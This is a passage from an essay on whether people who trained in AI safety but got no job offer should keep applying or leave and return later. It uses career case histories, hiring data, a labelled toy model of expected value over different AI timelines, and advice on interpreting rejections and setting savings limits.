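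Soares at first stayed at Google while serving as a MIRI research associate, and he gave MIRI a fair portion of his salary. He said at the time that he wasn't yet confident his research was worth more than his donations. He also needed an income, and thought MIRI should not put him at the top of its list if it began to support more full-time researchers.

According to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, a June 2015 announcement, Soares attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 and received a job offer soon after. He had been a research fellow for a little over a year when he became executive director.

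Soares had not worked in AI safety before Google, so this was a first entry rather than a return. But a former fellow could copy parts of his approach. Soares kept his salary while he tested himself, and MIRI could see his work at a workshop and in a part-time role before it hired him. The field was tiny then, though, and someone with the same record in 2026 would face far more competition.

Another engineer, the first at the recruitment company Triplebyte, took a less direct path. By 2017, their growing respect for Open Philanthropy's grantmaking had convinced them that earning to give was no longer the best use of their time. They stayed at the company for a few months on the advice of two prominent people in effective altruism, and later considered this a mistake. The engineer then quit, studied machine learning and volunteered for MIRI, interviewing candidates about technical subjects.

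Paul Christiano gave the engineer a month's trial at OpenAI, which ended without an offer because they needed to learn more machine learning. They joined MIRI instead, where they could help with recruitment and their experience of functional programming, a coding style MIRI used, was an advantage. Their move to MIRI shows how much the right employer matters, though the trial would have looked like a failure to anyone who knew only about OpenAI.

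Jeff Kaufman made a similar move, but into pandemic detection. He had gone back to Google in 2017 to earn money for donations because he couldn't find anything else that suited him. When he looked again five years later, he found several strong options for a software engineer. Nothing in his account suggests that he had spent those years preparing for the change, and the available jobs may have changed more than he had.

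### Why returns would leave few traces

Even if many people came back, few would have written about it publicly. MATS had about 157 alumni from its first four programmes. If between a fifth and two-fifths of them left at some point (31 to 63 people), and a third of those have since returned, there would be 10 to 21 returners. If one in ten of them wrote about it, there would be one or two posts, which might not mention MATS. The proportions are guesses, but they show why a lack of published cases is weak evidence that nobody returns.

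Programme records don't make returners easier to find. ARENA groups its participants by what they were doing when they joined, so someone who finished a fellowship in 2022 and then spent three years at a software company would probably appear as a software engineer. A class that looks like all newcomers could include several people who have returned to the field. MATS records whether someone has applied before, but not whether they had worked in AI safety and left. Snapshots of current jobs don't show this either.

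The largest training classes are also recent, so many of the people who left have had little time to come back.

The existing accounts are skewed towards success. People who have changed career successfully have good news and advice to share, and organisations like to publish their stories because such stories attract applicants. Irpan thought changing jobs was a big enough event to require a blog post. Prometheus wrote that they normally didn't talk about how badly things had gone and hardly let themselves complain about it even in private. Someone who applied for safety jobs again after three years in finance and heard nothing back would have even less reason to tell people.

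*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is an exception. It describes a failed career switch the way engineers write up a system crash, so that other people could comment on what went wrong. It also advises readers not to base decisions on this one story and to look for a survey of people who have tried the same thing. No such survey exists for people who have returned to AI safety.

This bias affects accounts of the routes as well as the results. Soares went to a workshop and got a job, but most people who go to workshops don't get one, and they rarely write about it. The published stories can show that a route has worked for somebody, but not how often it works.

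### Returning along with everyone else

A hiring boom brings in more applicants as well as more jobs. At about 120 advertisements a month, the 80,000 Hours board would list about 1,440 jobs a year. If 43% of those were for people with research skills, as in Żurek's data, there would be about 620 such jobs across all levels of experience. Żurek estimates that there will be 2,000 to 2,500 new fellowship graduates in 2026, or three to four for each of those jobs. The real ratio could be lower, because many jobs never reach the board, or higher, because PhD students, engineers and earlier fellows are applying too.

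Interest in training has also grown. ARENA received about 280 applications for the round before January 2026 and about 370 for the January round. Someone who applies to return in a good year therefore competes with more people who have just finished a project with a well-known mentor and can ask for a fresh reference.

Kidd thought in January 2026 that young applicants had another advantage because they constantly used the latest AI tools, while people in some office jobs did not. This lack of practice is probably less of a problem now for a software engineer whose employer has adopted coding agents, but it could still hurt someone returning from a workplace that restricts them.

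Waiting for a quieter period would not necessarily make returning easier. In 2023, when grants were scarce, layoffs and heavier workloads at technology companies pushed some engineers towards AI safety. One left the self-driving car company Waymo after a hiring freeze and layoffs increased their workload, and ended up in interpretability research. Another left Amazon, partly because of layoffs and partly because GPT-4's release made safety work seem more urgent. A former fellow trying to return that year would have been competing with both of them for less grant money.

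## Is it better to leave or to keep applying?

A trainee with no offer can search full-time, do another fellowship, or take an outside job and either apply occasionally or stop applying. The best choice depends mostly on how likely they are to get an offer. How soon they expect advanced AI also matters, but its effect is less simple than people often assume.

### What each course costs

The table uses an American software developer who could earn the median of $133,000 a year. Someone with worse prospects outside AI safety gives up less by searching.

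| Course | Pay given up | What it adds to the next application | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of full-time search | About $66,000 | Time for a project and for meeting people, but no new employer or referee | Some graduate recruitment rounds, and any later attempt the savings would have paid for |
| A three-month fellowship | About $19,000, after a stipend of $4,800 a month | A research project and a fresh reference from a mentor | Little the first time, but each repeat delays a normal career |
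| An outside job with four applications a year | None, but about 90 hours of free time | Work experience, a manager's reference and savings | Roles that need an immediate start, and some contacts |
| An outside job with no plan to return | None | Work experience, if the person changes their mind | Nothing formally, but contacts and interest fade fastest |

The 90 hours assume that each application takes 22 hours, as one applicant's did for MATS. Most job applications are shorter.

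A second fellowship is attractive because it costs little and produces a reference, but the trainee has to get in first. Short fellowships and grants can also pay just enough to live on, which removes the pressure to find a job with long-term prospects. One rule of thumb comes from academia, where people expect to do one postdoc, consider two acceptable, and also start looking elsewhere after that.

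People who give up on returning to AI safety can make commitments that someone planning to return would avoid, such as training for a long professional qualification or buying a house in a town with no safety employers. The table leaves out this advantage.

### The case for outside experience

Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety at the time, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that most people in effective altruism should spend their first few years building career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, reputation and money that make later work more effective. Most of the best mentors work outside the movement, and Ngo suggested a PhD with a good supervisor or a startup with an experienced founder. Ngo guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become worth more to an employer than they cost in pay and supervision. After some years elsewhere, the same person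 might be over ten times as valuable. Ngo was very unsure of both numbers and gave no data for either.

One part of the argument fits AI safety well, since the field has too few senior people to train juniors. But Ngo also expected the number of jobs to grow fast enough for people who left to return. That part fits less well, because applicants have multiplied along with safety jobs.

Ngo also considered the worry that employers would prefer people who had stayed close to the community, and replied that a strong bias like this would be another reason to spread people across many employers. That may be good for a movement, but it doesn't help someone who comes back and can't get an interview. A commenter with more than nine years' experience outside the movement raised this problem under *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?*, a post encouraging rejected applicants. The commenter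 had the impression that employers preferred people who knew the movement well to people with more ordinary work experience, but had not checked who got the jobs.

An unremarkable job can still teach a lot. One person in effective altruism did a probation period at Longview Philanthropy and a three-week trial at GiveWell, but neither led to a job. They thought they had misjudged what their assessors wanted. They then spent three years at an animal non-profit under an unengaged manager, where they learned to plan projects, delegate and hire. Afterwards they had offers from organisations they were excited about.

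*Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* describes two similar cases. Brendan, who worked in journalism and communications, spent three or four years in other public and private jobs while volunteering and writing a blog about effective giving. He now leads communications at the School for Moral Ambition. Richie, who had a PhD in evolutionary psychology, retrained in data science after several rejections and worked for three years as an AI consultant. He met his future boss at a conference in Cambridge in 2023 and became director of research at Bryant Research, a think tank that serves animal advocacy. None of the three returned to AI safety, and published accounts favour successes. Still, all three had stayed connected to the movement or gone back to its events, which suggests that outside experience helps more when people in the movement know about it.

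For software developers, the usual version of this advice is to build skills in an ordinary job, apply for direct work every 6 to 12months, and move when they get an offer. Applying regularly prevents the common mistake of spending years building skills after employers would already have hired them. It also lets them concentrate on their outside job between applications without wondering whether they are missing something.

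The choice of job matters here, because a developer who builds the same kind of website for five years may learn little after the first. Applicants can ask a prospective employer whether a senior developer will have an hour a week to answer their questions and give feedback. A manager is less likely to promise this carelessly than to promise that a new hire will "learn a lot", which almost any manager will do.

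### If advanced AI is only a few years away

People who expect AI to automate its own development within one to four years think this advice is out of date. If a few decisions in that period settle how the technology develops, someone who spends those years working at an online shop may miss the time that mattered most. In 2025, 80,000 Hours moved its focus towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and described a limited time to influence it before laws and norms are in place. People who leave also lose touch with contacts from a fellowship.

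Supporters of urgency add that people who prepare for a short timeline usually lose little if the timeline turns out to be long, whereas a slow plan may be useless if it is short. This argument is more convincing for someone choosing between research topics than for someone spending their savings on a job search.

More recent advice from 80,000 Hours is less one-sided. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi on 7 May 2026. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress levels off for perhaps several decades. Todd said that forecasters with good records put the chance of automated AI research during 2026 at about 10%, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic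 put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

Todd thinks most people shouldn't plan as if only the next three years matter. A new graduate can do little in the fastest scenario, but someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much. The opportunity to influence AI shrinks over time while a person's ability grows, so Todd suggests aiming for a date somewhat later than the earliest plausible one. Established people have less to gain from waiting and can concentrate on the near term.

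Todd recommends that people who apply widely and get no offers spend the next one or two years learning a useful skill wherever they can, such as at a startup, in a government department or in another cause. Todd also suggests contributing from an existing job, such as by donating or explaining AI risks to others. So even an organisation that takes short timelines seriously advises some people to leave for a while, though for less time than the three or more years the returners above spent away.

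80,000 Hours' *Career capital* gives an example with a five-year horizon. If a year of preparation makes someone 30% more productive for the remaining four, they produce 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5. A two-month search for a safety job after the detour would cancel that small gain.

But this example compares preparation with a useful job that the person already has. A trainee without an offer gives up only a *chance* of such a job by leaving. Much of the disagreement about outside experience comes from confusing these two decisions. The case for accepting a good safety job is strong on a short horizon, but for someone without an offer, the choice depends on how much another year of trying would raise the chance of getting one.

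A long detour may also be unnecessary. Daniel Ziegler, a new graduate who could code, asked Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, how to get into safety research. Ziegler studied with a housemate for six weeks, read 20 to 30 papers and practised the main algorithms, then got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years before joining the Horizon Fellowship, and was working on congressional hearings in under two years. 80,000 Hours chose both as success stories, and Ziegler applied when the field was much smaller. Even so, their cases are a good reason to ask an employer what an applicant lacks before spending two years on experience that may not be needed.

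### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how the chance of an offer interacts with the horizon, the point after which a person's work no longer makes a difference. A year in a safety job is worth 100 points, and a year in an outside job is worth 10 because the person donates. A year spent searching full-time, or combining a fellowship with job applications, is worth nothing in itself. Any offer arrives at the end of a year, and the person then keeps the safety job until the horizon.

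The model has two trainees, who both already have a place on another fellowship if they want it. The "near miss" often reaches final interviews, while the "long shot" rarely gets past the first stage and has a tenth of the near miss's chance of success each year.

| Chance of an offer | Near miss | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| A year of full-time search | 30% | 3% |
| A year with another fellowship | 40% | 4% |
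| First year in an outside job, with occasional applications | 10% | 1% |
| Each later year in an outside job, with occasional applications | 20% | 2% |

Anyone who hasn't found an AI safety job after a year of searching or a fellowship takes an outside job and keeps applying occasionally. Work by people who enter AI safety after at least two years outside counts for 150 points a year instead of 100, because they need less supervision. The next table gives the expected total for each option.

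| Course in the first year | Near miss, 3 years | Near miss, 15 years | Long shot, 3 years | Long shot, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time search | 80 | 1,330 | 26 | 384 |
| Another fellowship | 97 | 1,340 | 28 | 395 |
| Outside job with occasional applications | 73 | 1,438 | 35 | 396 |
| Outside job with no plan to return | 30 | 150 | 30 | 150 |

For the near-miss candidate with three years left, another fellowship is the best option and full-time search is second. With at least five years left, taking an outside job and applying occasionally is better than searching full-time, and with at least nine it is also better than the fellowship.

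This reversal depends on the bonus for outside experience. Without it, the near miss should choose the fellowship on the 15-year horizon too, because a longer horizon leaves more years of safety work after an early offer. The outside job is better only if experience makes each later year of safety work about 25% more valuable. Anyone who thinks a junior safety job teaches as much as an outside job should therefore keep trying for the safety job, whatever their timeline.

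For the long shot, leaving is better even with three years left. Full-time search costs a year of outside work and raises the chance of an offer by only two percentage points. Let *S* be the value of a safety year, *O* the value of an outside year, *T* the horizon in years and *g* the amount by which searching raises the chance of an offer. Ignoring the benefits of experience, a year of searching is worthwhile only if:

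*g* × (*T* − 1) × (*S* − *O*) > *O*

With three years left, *g* has to exceed 10 / (2 × 90), or about 5.6 percentage points. With 15 years left, it only has to exceed 0.8 points. So a short horizon is a reason to hurry only for people with a decent chance. For everyone else, it makes searching harder to justify, because fewer years remain in which a job could make up for the year they lost.

If a long-shot trainee donates nothing, a year in an outside job is worth 0, and searching full-time comes out ahead over three years, by 7 points to 5. But that 2-point gain equals only 2% of a year in a safety job, and the trainee would give up a year's pay for it.

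Nobody knows which horizon is right, so a trainee has to weigh them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates how likely each timeline is from how much good a person could do in it. In the model, a near miss who chooses the fellowship over the outside job gains 24 points if the horizon is 3 years and loses 98 if it is 15, so they would need to be at least 80% sure of the short horizon to prefer the fellowship. If safety work mattered four times as much on the short horizon, being 50% sure would be enough.

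These numbers are made up, and a trainee should replace them with their own. The chance of an offer matters most and is the easiest to learn more about.

### What rejections reveal

Rejections are hard to interpret without an idea of the odds. Someone with a 1% chance of success at each application would have a 74% chance of getting 30 rejections in a row. At 3% per application, the chance of 30 rejections would be 40%, and at 10% only 4%. So 30 rejections are good evidence against being a very strong candidate for those roles, but they barely distinguish an average applicant from one with almost no chance. 80,000 Hours' *How to actually get a job* describes 20 rejections as normal early in a career, and estimates that it takes 20 to 100 leads to find one good job. A lead can be a vacancy or just a friend who may know of one.

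The stage at which rejections come is a more useful guide to whether to keep applying. A commenter under *Rejected from all the "EA" Jobs you applied for?* suggests estimating the chance of an offer by dividing the share of applications that reached the final stage by the usual number of finalists. A trainee who reached the final stage in two of 20 applications, with four finalists each time, has an estimated 2.5% chance per application (10% ÷ 4). Another 20 similar applications would give about a 40% chance of at least one offer. This trainee should probably continue, while someone who got no interviews from 20 applications should change something first.

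Several kinds of rejection deserve different responses:

- Form rejections at the CV stage mostly show that the application didn't stand out. Twenty of them for the same CV are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.
- A failed work test is better evidence about skill, especially if the employer explains what was missing or if two employers give the same reason.
- A rejection for lack of experience is a reason to go and get experience, because more applications won't supply it.
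- A narrow loss in a final round is a reason to ask about similar vacancies and to apply again.

The same commenter offers a test for whether a single application is worth the time. A 1% chance of an offer worth $20,000 is worth $200, so an applicant who values their time at $20 an hour should apply if the first stage takes an hour. All the stages together might take 40 hours, or $800 (the comment gives $400 by mistake), but anyone who reaches the later stages has a much better chance than 1% and can redo the calculation. By this test, a 22-hour application for an offer of the same value needs at least a 2.2% chance of success.

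### Setting a date and a savings limit

People find it hard to stop in the middle of a search, when the next application might succeed. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends reviewing a plan every 6 to 24 months, or deciding in advance what result would prompt a rethink. Its example is an academic who will reconsider their career if they haven't published a set number of papers by a certain date. A trainee could decide to search full-time until 30 June and then take a job outside AI safety unless they have reached at least two final rounds. One mid-career professional set a limit in hours instead, and would have changed direction or given up after about 100 hours without any encouraging sign. Their search took about that long, spread over five months and more than 20 applications.

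The savings limit should leave enough money to find an outside job. 80,000 Hours puts the average spell of unemployment in the United States at six months. A trainee with $30,000 who spends $3,000 a month could live for ten months, but should stop searching full-time for safety jobs after four, when the remaining $18,000 would cover six more. If they wait until the money runs out, they will have to take the first job they can get, which may teach them nothing. They can avoid a sudden switch by sending perhaps a quarter of their applications outside the field from the start.

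80,000 Hours also suggests writing down a preferred plan, some nearby alternatives and a "Plan Z" that would pay the bills if everything else failed. Megan Cansfield, who wanted to advise on international AI agreements, planned to fall back on corporate investigations, a field she had worked in before and that tends to hold up in recessions. Instead, she found a job analysing Chinese social media for the US embassy in Beijing, advised an American security agency in 2024 and won a fellowship at GovAI in 2025. The embassy job built skills useful in AI policy, so it was a much shorter detour than returning to investigations would have been.

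### Keeping a return possible

People who leave for a few years can lose interest as well as contacts. 80,000 Hours recommends staying involved in small ways, such as going to conferences, volunteering or donating 1% of income. For the median developer, 1% is $1,330 a year, and giving that much might be enough to keep someone reading about how the money is used.

*Keeping everyone motivated*, a post by a PhD student in environmental science, argues that local effective altruism groups should do more for people who don't get jobs in the movement. These people may associate the movement with failure, and a group of friends who meet for years could prevent that. In the comments, the author suggests that members could help each other find work and pay into a shared fund for anyone who needs time for a project. A commenter from London replied that most people they met there already combined an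 ordinary career with donations and a local group. A trainee who lives far from any group would have to rely on online contact and the occasional conference.

A reasonable minimum is one conference a year, one small public project, a message to an old mentor when there is something to show them, and a round of applications every 6 to 12 months. The applications are most worth keeping because they show whether employers' views of the person have changed. If the person gets an offer and realizes they don't want it, they can stop applying with a clear conscience.
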